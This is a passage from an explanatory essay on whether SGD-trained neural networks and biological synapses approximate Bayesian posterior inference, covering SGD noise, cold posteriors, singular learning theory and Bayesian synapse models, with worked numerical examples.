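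step size = 2 × batch size / (number of examples × noise variance)

The one-weight example shows how particular this match is. Suppose the learner draws observations one at a time from a fixed set whose values have variance 1, and always moves a tenth of the way towards the latest one:

new w = old w + 0.1 × (y − old w)

Each step keeps 0.9 of the previous deviation from the average, and so 0.81 of its variance. The new observation adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01. In the long run the variance V stops changing, so V = 0.81V + 0.01, which gives V = 0.01/0.19 = 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053.

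The posterior variance is 1/(1 + n), which equals 0.1/1.9 when n is 18 and for no other number of observations. With a million observations, the posterior variance would be over 50,000 times smaller, but the learner would still bounce around just as widely. To match the posterior, it needs a step of 2/(n + 2), which is 1/3 for four observations and about two millionths for a million. (The formula from Mandt and colleagues gives 2/n, which pairs a step of 0.1 with 20 observations. The small gap arises because they treat training as continuous, and because the update used here leaves out the prior.)

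SGD doesn't make this adjustment itself, so someone has to choose the step size to approximate the posterior. Mandt and colleagues present their result as a way to use SGD for approximate inference, and don't claim that every SGD run already performs it.

With many weights, a single step size can usually achieve an approximate match at best. An exact match under the four assumptions requires rescaling the slope by the inverse of the full table of noise variances and correlations. The computing resources needed for this grow with the square of the number of weights, which the paper describes as impractical in many real settings. The paper tested its predictions on linear and logistic regression, where the predicted spread agreed well with the observed spread. Deep networks are far more complex than these models and fit the assumptions less well in several ways.

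### Noise with the wrong shape

One problem is that batch noise is not *isotropic*. Isotropic noise is equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between directions. If batch noise were isotropic, the right step size would give an exact match under the assumptions above.

In the earlier example with two weights, the learner observes only the sum w₁ + w₂, so the posterior variance of the difference w₁ − w₂ remains 2, as in the prior. SGD instead gives the difference a variance of 0 in the long run. Changing the batch pushes both weights by the same amount, which never affects their difference. Only the penalty that represents the prior acts on the difference, and it steadily pulls it to zero. No step size can fix this, because there is no noise in that direction to scale up. Mandt and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, and suggest adding very weak isotropic noise to make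 the assumption hold.

Deep networks seem to be closer to the bad case. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the batch noise in three small image classifiers. Its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, so nearly all of the noise lay in a tiny fraction of the directions.

Their result supports Cannell less than their title suggests. They define a new loss as minus the log of SGD's long-run distribution, multiplied by a constant, and show that SGD minimizes the average of this loss minus an entropy term. The same would be true of almost any random process that settles into a stable distribution. Their proof that the new loss equals the one the engineer chose only if the noise is isotropic is more informative. If the noise isn't isotropic, SGD performs variational inference using the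 new loss instead of the engineer's.

Chaudhari and Soatto also predict that non-isotropic noise makes the weights travel in closed loops. To test this, they trained a very small network for 100,000 passes over shrunken images of handwritten digits. The weights' movement kept a slow periodic component, and their positions stayed correlated over long stretches, which random jitter around a minimum would not produce. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) also conclude that such noise need not lead to the kind of equilibrium that Langevin dynamics reaches.

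The strength of the noise can also change as the network learns. When a network fits every example perfectly, the slope on each example is zero, so the choice of batch adds no noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, analyzed this effect in networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. If the training labels contain no random errors, the noise affecting each feature fades as the network learns it, and the long-run distribution of that feature's strength shrinks to a single point. With random errors in the labels, they found a distribution that is roughly a bell curve, although they suspect that it too would eventually shrink to a point.

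Batch noise also may not be very important. Corlouer and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which image networks and transformers switched from high to low noise during training. These networks converged to the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout. If that holds generally, random sampling is unlikely to explain why trained networks work well, though this doesn't affect the variational derivation.

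### Stopping before equilibrium

A long-run distribution describes training only if training lasts long enough to reach it. Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail in the early search phase, and that SGD starts sampling from its long-run distribution only when it is close to a minimum. Engineers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the random movement of the weights until they settle near one point, regardless of the posterior variance.

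SGD can take a long time to reach equilibrium, even when the loss is a simple bowl. With one weight and the step size tuned to match the posterior, SGD needs about 2.3 passes through a large data set to reduce its starting error to 1%. A second weight with a thousandth of the curvature would need about 2,300 passes at the same step size. Mandt and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, no sampler based on batches can produce more than one useful independent sample per pass.

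When the loss has several minima, convergence to the posterior can take impractically long. Suppose two valleys are separated by a ridge where the loss is higher by 0.01 per example. With 10,000 examples, the total loss is 100 higher on the ridge. The typical crossing time for Langevin dynamics grows roughly exponentially with this difference, which gives a factor of exp(100), or about 10^43. The posterior may give each valley a probability of one half, but a real training run will end in whichever valley it happened to enter.

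This is why the order of the limits matters. If the noise goes to zero first, the learner follows plain gradient descent and stays in its starting valley however long it runs. If time goes to infinity first, a Langevin learner crosses between the valleys many times, and reducing the noise afterwards concentrates it in the deepest one. A proof that takes the limits in one order doesn't apply to a learner that follows the other. Neither order gives the posterior, which requires unlimited time with the noise held at one particular strength.

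In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) present a theory that identifies the most probable solution given the data, and they treat whether an optimizer reaches it as a separate question. They then check the theory in a small network with both Bayesian sampling and Adam. The derivations don't establish how close real training comes to the Bayesian solution, so only experiments of this kind can measure it.

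### Optimizers that keep the uncertainty

If ordinary optimizers are Bayesian methods with parts removed, it should be possible to restore some of them. For a long time this didn't work well for large networks. According to Khan and Rue, Bayesian methods performed poorly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until Osawa and colleagues used optimizers based on natural gradients in 2019. One of these optimizers matched Adam's performance and estimated uncertainty better.

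Estimating the curvature with little computation was difficult. The 2019 method squared the slope for each example separately, which standard software handles badly. *Improved Variational Online Newton* (IVON) avoids this step. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains that IVON keeps a mean and a variance for each weight and estimates the curvature from ordinary batch slopes.

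It can do so because it evaluates the slope at randomly shifted weights. Multiplying the slope by the shift and dividing by the variance of the shifts gives the curvature on average. In the one-weight example, suppose w starts at 1.45 and is shifted by +0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability. The slope is then +2 or −2, so the product is 0.8 either way. Dividing by the variance of the shifts, 0.16, gives 5, which is the correct precision.

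In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) tested IVON by training networks from scratch, including the language model GPT-2 and a common type of image network called a ResNet. IVON consistently matched or outperformed Adam with nearly the same amount of computation, and it gave better estimates of the uncertainty in its predictions. They also used IVON to improve the fine-tuning and merging of language models, to predict how well a network would do on new data, and to estimate how sensitive it was to individual parts of the training data.

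These results counter the old objection that variational methods are too slow or inaccurate for deep learning, at least up to the size of GPT-2, which is tiny next to the leading models of 2026. They give less support to the claim that Adam was already Bayesian. IVON takes about as much computation to train with as Adam but provides more usable information about the model's uncertainty, so two learners can use about the same compute and approximate the posterior to different degrees.

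IVON still only approximates exact inference. It treats the weights as independent, so its result is at best a factorized approximation, which makes it overconfident. Using the uncertainty also takes extra computation after training. To make a prediction, IVON draws several settings of the weights from its bell curve, runs the network once with each, and averages the outputs.

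## Whether trained networks match the Bayesian posterior

Experimenters can measure how close training comes to the posterior without knowing which derivation, if any, explains the result. The best-known experiments, from 2020 and 2021, used small networks and at first seem to contradict each other.

### Counting functions

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares functions instead of weights, because networks with different weights can behave identically. It defines a function as a complete set of answers on a fixed test set. In the main experiment, a network learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. With two possible answers for each test image, there are 2^100 possible functions, or about 10^30, and a network this large could in principle produce any of them while classifying every training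 image correctly.

To estimate how often SGD reaches each function, they trained the network a million times. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its answers on the test images.

The Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce a given function. In the simplest version, the likelihood is 1 if the function fits all the training data and 0 otherwise. Drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the draws that fit would then give the posterior. That would take too long with 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation. In a very wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint bell curve. Such a distribution over functions is called a *Gaussian process*, and with a squared-error loss its posterior has an exact formula.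 They drew a million functions from this posterior.

SGD and the Bayesian posterior had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior probability, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of both. For these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function has a probability of about 10^−30. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

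A factor of ten is small on that scale, but it matters a lot when predicting what a particular network will do. A function that SGD reaches in 10% of runs could have a posterior probability of only a few percent.

The researchers found similar correlations for convolutional networks (a type designed for images) on photographs of clothing, for an LSTM (a type that reads text word by word) on 45,000 film reviews, and for a small network on measurements of the ionosphere. They also tried four variants of SGD, including Adam. The agreement was weaker in some of these cases, possibly because the more common classification loss required a further approximation to the posterior.

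### What "almost" covers

The full title answers its question with "Well, almost". One reason is that training depends on settings that the posterior knows nothing about. Mingard and colleagues trained the digit classifier using Adam with different batch sizes:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
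| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

The posterior is the same in every row, yet the error more than doubles between the best and the worst.

The agreement also depends on clean data. When the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels, the functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. The average error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the posterior. Random labels make the posterior less concentrated on a few simple functions, and SGD then often finds functions that have little posterior probability.

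### A prior over functions

Under the simplest likelihood, every function that fits the training data perfectly has a likelihood of 1, so any difference in their posterior probability comes from the prior. If SGD roughly follows the posterior, it must also roughly follow the prior among these functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that good generalization comes mainly from the architecture, which makes simple functions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. In their view, SGD has a smaller effect that matters for tuning but doesn't explain why large networks generalize at all.

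Their explanation doesn't require SGD to reach the long-run distribution of a random sampler. If one function occupies a region of weight space many orders of magnitude larger than another's, more starting points will probably lead to it, even if training stops as soon as the network gets a perfect score. They compare this to evolution, where a population tends to first find the structures that many genomes can produce.

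*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the hypothesis that training amounts to sampling from the posterior as a useful starting point, but probably false for real-world networks. The weaker version requires only that the optimizer choose among low-loss weights "in a reasonably fair way" relative to the prior.

The result supports Cannell's first premise in the sampling sense. One training run is roughly one draw from a distribution, and the finished network contains no record of the other possible draws. The result gives less support to his use of compute. As in the one-weight example, nearly the same inference could be done with far more compute, here by drawing random weights until one set fits the data.

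### Cold posteriors

A Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability, rather than predicting from a single draw. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that this average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. It did better when they artificially sharpened the posterior.

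They sharpened it with a *temperature* T:

sharpened posterior ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

T = 1 gives the true posterior, and a posterior with T below 1 is called *cold*. In the bag-of-coins example, the odds that the coin is two-headed after three heads are 8 to 1 at T = 1 and 64 to 1 at T = 1/2. In the one-weight example, lowering T to 1/10 leaves the mean at 1.45 and cuts the variance from 0.2 to 0.02. This has the same effect as counting every observation 1/T times and raising the prior to the power 1/T. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single most probable setting, which ordinary training with weight decay is meant to find.

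Wenzel and colleagues tested the image classifier ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and another network on film reviews. For the photographs, predictions improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10. Even at T = 1/10,000, where each photograph in effect counts ten thousand times, the averaged predictions were better than those of the true posterior or a single SGD network. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that several earlier papers on Bayesian networks had used cold posteriors, in at least one case because of a programming mistake.

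They first suspected their sampling method, a relative of SGLD, but on very small networks its results matched those of a more exact sampler, and changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. The prior looked more suspicious. When they drew ResNet-20 weights at random from N(0, 1), each resulting network put most of the photographs into the same few classes. Changing the variance of the prior didn't help, and larger networks needed colder posteriors.

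This need not contradict the idea that architectures come with a good prior over functions. A prior can favour simple functions and still put a lot of probability on useless ones, because a function that gives every photograph the same label is about as simple as a function can be. Mingard and colleagues considered only functions that fit all the training data, which excludes such useless functions. They also note that the all-or-nothing likelihood resembles a low-temperature version of the usual loss, so part of what they compared SGD with was already a rather cold posterior.

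### Sampling the posterior at great length

Wenzel and colleagues' sampler may not have reached the true posterior in the larger networks. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by using *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, a method that treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the loss surface. It simulates the particle's motion in many small steps, computing the slope of the loss on all the data at each step, and then accepts or rejects the final position. Accepting or rejecting corrects for errors in the simulation, so the samples converge to the posterior if the method runs long enough.

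On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps. The researchers ran three chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 of each. In total, the three chains took about 61 million passes through the data, on up to 512 of Google's specialized AI chips. By comparison, Wenzel and colleagues trained their ordinary SGD network for 200 passes.

The average over these samples, at T = 1, was more accurate than either a single SGD network or an average of 50 separately trained networks. On film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy than any other temperature tested. The true posterior can therefore predict very well, which rules out the most worrying interpretation of the cold-posterior result. These results also mean a single trained network doesn't match the Bayesian predictions.

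A *deep ensemble*, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks, comes closer. Its predictions were about as close to the long-run sampler's as SGLD's were, and closer than a standard variational method's, although all three differed noticeably from the sampler's. Running ordinary SGD many times and averaging the predictions is therefore a fairly good way to approximate Bayesian predictions.

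Even 61 million passes may not have captured the whole posterior. If the chains had fully explored it, they would have looked alike. Their predictions were similar, with 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 passing a standard convergence test, but some of the weights clearly differed between chains. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the chains explored the range of predictions much better than the range of weights.

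Surprisingly, the Bayesian average did worse than all the other methods compared when the researchers blurred or otherwise corrupted the test photographs. At high levels of corruption, even a single SGD network beat it. A posterior is a good guide when new data resemble the training data, but it gives little information about which weights will work on data that differ. Cooling the posterior made it more robust.

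The sampler used about 300,000 times as many passes as the SGD baseline in the earlier study. It was more accurate on familiar images but less robust on corrupted ones. Cannell ranks only efficient learners, so his ranking would exclude the sampler, even though it comes closer to the posterior than SGD does.

### Why cooling helps

Izmailov and colleagues traced much of the cold-posterior effect to *data augmentation*, which randomly flips and crops training images so that the network sees many versions of each. When they ran the earlier study's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. The extra versions carry some information that a standard likelihood doesn't count, so the calculated posterior is too wide, and cooling narrows it.

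This can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups also disagree about the best temperature in the film-review experiments, which didn't use augmented data. The groups used different samplers and different priors (the prior variance was 1 in the earlier study and 1/40 in the later one), and either difference might be responsible.

In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) suggest that the usual models assume too much label noise. People carefully checked the labels in benchmarks like CIFAR-10, so a second label for the same picture would tell a learner very little. The one-weight example shows how cooling could compensate. If the noise variance is 0.1 but the learner assumes it is 1, its posterior variance after four observations is 0.2 instead of 0.024. Cooling to T = 1/10 lowers it to 0.02.

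In that example, cooling also strengthens the prior, so it corrects the variance but leaves the mean at 1.45 when it should be 1.77. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. In Gaussian process regression, every temperature corresponds to an exact posterior under a different prior, but this equivalence doesn't hold for classification.

If they are right, a cold posterior may be close to the correct posterior under better assumptions. This is a reasonable fix, but it weakens the claim that trained networks match the Bayesian posterior, because a researcher who can choose the temperature after seeing the results has one more way to make a network look Bayesian.

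### Singular learning theory

The experiments with functions don't show why some functions occupy so much of weight space. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* partly explains this. In a neural network, many different settings of the weights produce the same function, so the lowest loss usually lies along lines or surfaces in weight space instead of at a single point. The theory measures how much of the weight space near such a solution has almost the same loss.

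Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and suppose the right output is always 0. Any weights with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 are perfect, and up to a constant the loss is (w₁w₂)². The table compares this with two simpler losses, for weights between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Where the loss is zero | Share of weights with loss below 0.0001 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | one point | 0.008% | 1 |
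| w₁² | one line | 1% | 1/2 |
| (w₁w₂)² | two crossing lines | 5.6% | 1/2 |

The *learning coefficient*, λ, describes how fast this share shrinks as the limit on the loss gets stricter. If V(ε) is the prior probability of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. (It is 2 at the crossing point in the last row, which is why that share is larger than the one above it.) In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ = d/2. In a *singular* model, where some changes to the weights make little or no difference, λ is lower.

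The learning coefficient matters because it affects how much posterior probability a region gets. With n observations and an average loss L at the minimum, weights make a substantial contribution only if their loss is within about 1/n of L. Their prior probability is about n^(−λ), so the region's total is about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of that total is the region's *free energy*:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

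The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower learning coefficient is more probable, by a factor that grows with the number of observations. At 10,000 observations, a difference of 2 in the coefficient gives a factor of 10^8. This preference comes from the geometry of the network, so the prior doesn't need to favor simplicity.

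When a more complicated solution fits better, the posterior can switch to it abruptly as the number of examples grows. Suppose the complicated solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per example and its learning coefficient is higher by 5. Ignoring smaller terms, the posterior favours the simple solution by about 10^10 to 1 after 1,000 examples and the complicated one by about 10^23 to 1 after 10,000, with the switch at around 4,200. The theory also shows that solutions with low learning coefficients have lower expected error under Bayesian prediction, as long as the network can represent the truth and the loss function is sufficiently smooth.

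### When SGD shows the same preference

All of this concerns the posterior, and SGD might behave differently. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the stages seen in SGD training.

The closest thing to a proof is in Larsson (2026), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, which studies a learner with Langevin noise that has reached zero loss and keeps moving among equally good weights. For example, the loss w₁⁴w₂² is zero on two lines, w₂ = 0, where the learning coefficient is 1/2, and w₁ = 0, where it is 1/4. A learner that starts on the line w₂ = 0 wanders along it, but the noise produces a pull towards w₁ = 0 that gets stronger as the learner approaches. Once it reaches the line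 w₁ = 0, which has the lower coefficient, it stays on that line. Larsson derives a similar drift for a broad class of losses.

Larsson doesn't prove that the learner's path converges to the one he derives. His result also requires noise of equal strength in every direction and excludes networks with sharp corners in their response, such as those built from the popular ReLU units. Batch noise vanishes when a network fits its training data perfectly, so plain SGD would not drift along the set of weights he studies.

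The experimental evidence is suggestive. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) compared the solutions SGD found with an SGLD approximation of the posterior. SGD's solutions tended to have low learning coefficients, but SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than the posterior did. The two distributions agreed almost entirely, but only after the researchers adjusted SGD's distribution with a temperature-like factor. They set this factor at 0.5 after checking how well different values fitted the SGD runs.

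In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. They calculated exact learning coefficients (λ) for small two-layer networks that learn to add whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a prime. With the prime 7 and 100 hidden units, for example, the network has 2,100 weights. Counting weights would give λ = 1,050, but their general formula gives 367.5 because only 735 combinations of the weights affect the output.

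Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower coefficient. In their experiments, the estimated coefficient tracked the start of generalization. But the free-energy formula describes the effect of adding data, while a grokking network is trained on the same data throughout. They therefore use the theory to determine which solution has the higher posterior probability, and treat when SGD moves between them as a separate question.

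Elliott and colleagues saw the coefficient change in the opposite direction. They extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a grid. The agent's performance improved in stages, and the coefficient rose with each improvement. This is also compatible with the formula, since a better fit can outweigh a higher coefficient, so a change in the coefficient alone can't confirm the theory. To test it, researchers also have to specify the difference in loss and justify treating more training steps as if they were more data.

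### How large the tested networks were

ResNet-20, the network in the most thorough sampling experiments, has about 270,000 weights. Judging by their layer sizes, Mingard and colleagues' digit classifier has about 1.9 million weights and their convolutional networks without pooling have over 20 million. Current large language models are at least thousands of times larger.

Researchers have applied related methods to transformers, but with a narrower aim. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate grids in which a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. At various points in training, they sampled a local posterior, whose prior is centred on the network's current weights. From the samples they predicted that the network would learn about paths faster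 from sparser grids, and retraining confirmed this. Local posteriors can therefore help researchers study training, but they can't show whether SGD reaches a region with the probability the full posterior assigns to it, because the prior keeps the samples near the weights SGD has already reached.

None of these experiments covers the pretraining of a large language model, and their methods would be hard to extend to it. Doubling the size of Mingard and colleagues' test set roughly squares the number of training runs required, so a million becomes a trillion. A laboratory may do a large pretraining run only once. A language model also sees much of its data about once, so 61 million passes over the data would amount to roughly 61 million pretraining runs. Shen and colleagues worked at a larger scale when they trained GPT-2 with a variational method, but they didn't measure the distance to the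 true posterior. Studies of whether language models use the examples in their input in a Bayesian way test the finished model, not how SGD arrived at its weights.

Extrapolating from the small experiments is also risky because Mingard and colleagues stopped training at a perfect score. A language model never reaches one on its pretraining data, since even an ideal reader often can't guess the next word. In that respect, pretraining may be closer to their experiment with randomized labels, where three quarters of the training runs ended in functions that didn't appear in the posterior samples.

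## Whether brains learn by Bayesian inference

Neuroscientists can't repeat the tests that worked for small networks, because they can't retrain a brain a million times from the same starting point. Their evidence comes instead from behaviour, recordings of neurons and models of synapses, and it bears on two separate hypotheses.

The *Bayesian brain hypothesis* holds that brains perceive and decide by combining prior knowledge with evidence from the senses. A separate hypothesis, about learning, holds that synapses change their strengths by Bayesian updating. A system can do the first without the second. For example, the transformer that played the number game gave nearly perfect Bayesian answers without changing any of its weights while it answered. Training a network consists of changing its weights, so Cannell's comparison depends on the hypothesis about synapses, but most of the familiar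 evidence is for the Bayesian brain hypothesis.

### Priors in perception and decisions

Shading is a classic example. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. The image fits both equally well, so the likelihoods are equal and what people see depends on the prior. People assume light comes from above, so they see a bump.

*Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) looked for such priors throughout the mouse brain. It used data from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that all run the same experiment. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre. The probability that the pattern appeared on the right alternated between 0.2 and 0.8 in blocks of 20 to 100 trials.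 The mouse got no signal when the block changed.

On some trials the pattern had no contrast, so the mouse could only guess from recent experience. The 139 mice were right on 58.7% of these trials. The researchers compared them with a simulated observer that makes the best possible estimate of the current block from past trials, then guesses each side in proportion to its estimated probability. This observer was right 61.1% of the time, which, as with the sampler in the coin game, is below the best possible score. The mice took about twice as long as the observer to adjust after a change of block, so they used a prior, but not optimally.

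The researchers then tried to predict the simulated observer's prior from the mice's brain activity just before each pattern appeared. They succeeded in 73 of 242 brain regions, when about 12 would have passed by chance. A stricter analysis that added a second type of recording left 58. These regions ranged from the early visual system to areas that control movement. On the trials without contrast, mice also chose the right side more often when their brain activity indicated a higher prior for that side. Findling and colleagues take the wide spread as support for the idea that brain areas pass probabilistic information back and forth, instead of adding the prior only when a decision is due.

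The result does not show how the mice arrive at their prior. A simple running average of where recent patterns appeared would rise and fall with the optimal estimate, so a region that stored only this average might produce the same result. The study also concerns what trained mice infer about the current block, not how their synapses learned the task.

An experiment with two monkeys shows why finding a prior in the brain isn't enough to establish Bayesian inference. Subramanian, Pearson and Sommer (2026), in *Selective encoding of priors for flexible categorization but not Bayesian inference*, had the monkeys judge whether a blurry spot had jumped while they were moving their eyes. A coloured cue indicated beforehand whether the probability of a jump was 0.2 or 0.8. The spot's displacement came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees when it jumped and 0.2 degrees when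 it counted as stationary.

A Bayesian should rely on the cue more when the spot is harder to see. The thresholds below follow from the study's formula for an ideal observer, using these two bell curves:

| Noise in the perceived position | Reports a jump above (cue 0.8) | Reports a jump above (cue 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 degrees | 0.38 degrees | 1.13 degrees |
| 0.9 degrees | always | 2.17 degrees |

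The blurrier the spot, the less the cue affected the monkeys' answers, which is the opposite of what a Bayesian would do. But they behaved as a Bayesian would with another kind of noise. Vision gets worse during a rapid eye movement, and the monkeys relied on the cue more when they had moved their eyes than when they had kept them still.

Meanwhile the researchers recorded from 79 neurons in the *frontal eye field*, a region at the front of the brain important for vision across eye movements. Once the spot had landed, 46 of them fired differently depending on the cue. This difference was about the same size with and without an eye movement, and it shrank as the spot became blurrier. The neurons therefore encoded the prior, but their activity matched only the behaviour that Bayes' rule fails to predict.

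Subramanian and colleagues explain that behaviour with a small network that learns a separate boundary between "jumped" and "stayed" for each cue. A blurry spot activates many of the network's input units, including those for displacements that it classifies the same way under either cue, so the cue matters less. The researchers suggest that other circuits produce the monkeys' Bayesian response to eye movements. The study covered only two animals and one brain region, so we don't yet know how common either arrangement is.

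The experiment also bears on Bowers and Davis's criticism that Bayesian modellers fit their models to the data after the fact. Griffiths and colleagues replied that a model can fail if its prior and likelihood are fixed in advance. In this experiment, the researchers set the prior themselves, and the ideal-observer model failed to predict the direction of the blur effect. The model that replaced it is more open to the criticism. It combines a Bayesian part with the line-drawing network, and the researchers chose weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for their simulations because these best matched the monkeys' behaviour.

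### A synapse that keeps an error bar

Aitchison, Pouget and Latham (2014), in *Probabilistic Synapses*, proposed that individual synapses are Bayesian learners. Each synapse has a target weight, the strength that would let the receiving neuron do its job as well as possible. The synapse doesn't know its target, so it keeps a best guess m and a variance v. At every time step of about 10 milliseconds, it updates both, approximately as follows:

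change in m = (v / F) × x × f − (m − prior mean) / τ

change in v = −(v² / F) × x² − 2 × (v − prior variance) / τ

Here x is 1 if the *presynaptic* neuron, the one sending the signal, has just fired, and 0 otherwise. The feedback f is a noisy measure of the difference between the voltage the receiving neuron should have had and the voltage it had, and F is the variance of f. τ describes how slowly the target weights drift as the animal and its surroundings change.

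In the first equation, v / F acts as the learning rate. Like the Kalman gain, it rises with uncertainty and falls with noise. In the second, the variance falls whenever the presynaptic neuron fires, because the feedback carries information about this synapse only then. The terms with τ pull both numbers back towards the prior, since old information becomes less reliable as the target drifts.

These equations contain the one-weight example from earlier. Suppose the neuron has a single synapse, the presynaptic neuron fires at every step, and the target never drifts, which removes the terms with τ. The feedback is then y − m, and its variance is v + 1, the synapse's own uncertainty plus noise of variance 1. This gives

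change in m = (y − m) × v / (v + 1)

new v = v − v² / (v + 1) = v / (v + 1)

If v starts at 1, the synapse corrects the same fractions of the error as in the earlier table, and its new variances are also the same.

The standard alternative in neuroscience is the *delta rule*, which has the same form as gradient descent on a squared error and gives all synapses the same fixed learning rate. In simulations, Aitchison and colleagues found that their rule tracked the target weights more accurately than the delta rule, even at the delta rule's best possible learning rate. The synapses' uncertainty estimates were also reasonable. Intervals meant to contain the target weight 95% of the time did so 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of feedback.

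The model treats each synapse separately, so like every factorized approximation it ignores how their uncertainties are related. *Learning as filtering* (Jegminat, Surace and Pfister, 2022) extended the model to neurons that communicate in precisely timed spikes, and included these relationships between synapses on the same neuron. This helps explain why, in experiments, when one synapse strengthens, neighbours that received no input tend to weaken.

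The earlier example with two weights shows how this can happen. After four observations of their sum, each weight has a mean of 1, and the correlation between them is −0.8. Suppose the learner then observes the first weight alone, with noise of variance 1, and sees 2. The first mean rises to 1.36, and the second falls to 0.71 because a larger first weight leaves less of the sum for the second. The separate-synapse model would leave the second mean at 1. But a neuron that tracked all these correlations would need a number for every pair of its synapses, and it is hard to see where it would store them.

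### What the synapse model predicts

The second equation implies a specific relationship between a neuron's firing rate and the uncertainty of its synapses. Let r be the fraction of time steps in which the presynaptic neuron fires. In the long run, the variance settles where the information from spikes balances the drift:

v² × r / F = 2 × (prior variance − v) / τ

When v is far below the prior variance, the right-hand side is nearly constant, so v is proportional to 1/√r. A synapse whose presynaptic neuron fires four times as often should have half the variance and learn half as fast per spike.

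To test this directly, experimenters would have to measure how fast individual synapses learn in a living animal over long periods, but plasticity experiments usually measure only how much a synapse changes. Aitchison and colleagues therefore added a separate hypothesis that would let experimenters measure the uncertainty. The voltage that a single spike produces in the receiving neuron varies a lot from one spike to the next, even at the same synapse. They proposed that the variance of this response equals v, so that each response is a random draw from the synapse's distribution over its target weight. If so, the variance of the response divided by its mean should fall as the firing rate rises, with a slope of −1/2 on log-log axes.

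Aitchison and a larger group later tested this prediction on existing recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The original experimenters had measured how active neurons were in the living animal, and how strong and how variable the connections between them were in slices of the same tissue. Across 136 data points the slope was −0.62, which is close to the prediction. The model had no adjustable number that could change the predicted slope, though the height of the line was fitted to the data. But the reported significance levels imply a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so any predicted slope between −0.2 and −1 would have fit about as well. The recordings also contain no measurements of learning, so they can support the claim that uncertainty sets the learning rate only indirectly, and only if the added hypothesis about variability is true.

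Researchers have also tried to derive whole circuits from Bayesian inference. Hiratani and Latham (2020), in *Rapid Bayesian learning in the mammalian olfactory system*, modelled how a mammal might learn to recognise smells. Their model circuit estimates which odours are present, allowing for uncertainty about its own weights, then uses the result to update them. It learned from far fewer sniffs than an older model, and the equations for the first stage matched the anatomy of the olfactory bulb almost perfectly. The rest of the circuit matched less well. To get a plausible design for learning which smells bring rewards, Hiratani and Latham had to add connections that their Bayesian derivation hadn't produced, which they describe as a limitation of the approach in complicated systems.

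### Synapses that wander

*Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference* (Kappel, Habenschuss and colleagues, 2015) proposed a different kind of Bayesian synapse. Its strength keeps changing at random, and the time it spends at each value reflects the posterior. The synapse doesn't store a variance. In discrete time, its rule is the Langevin update described earlier for network training.

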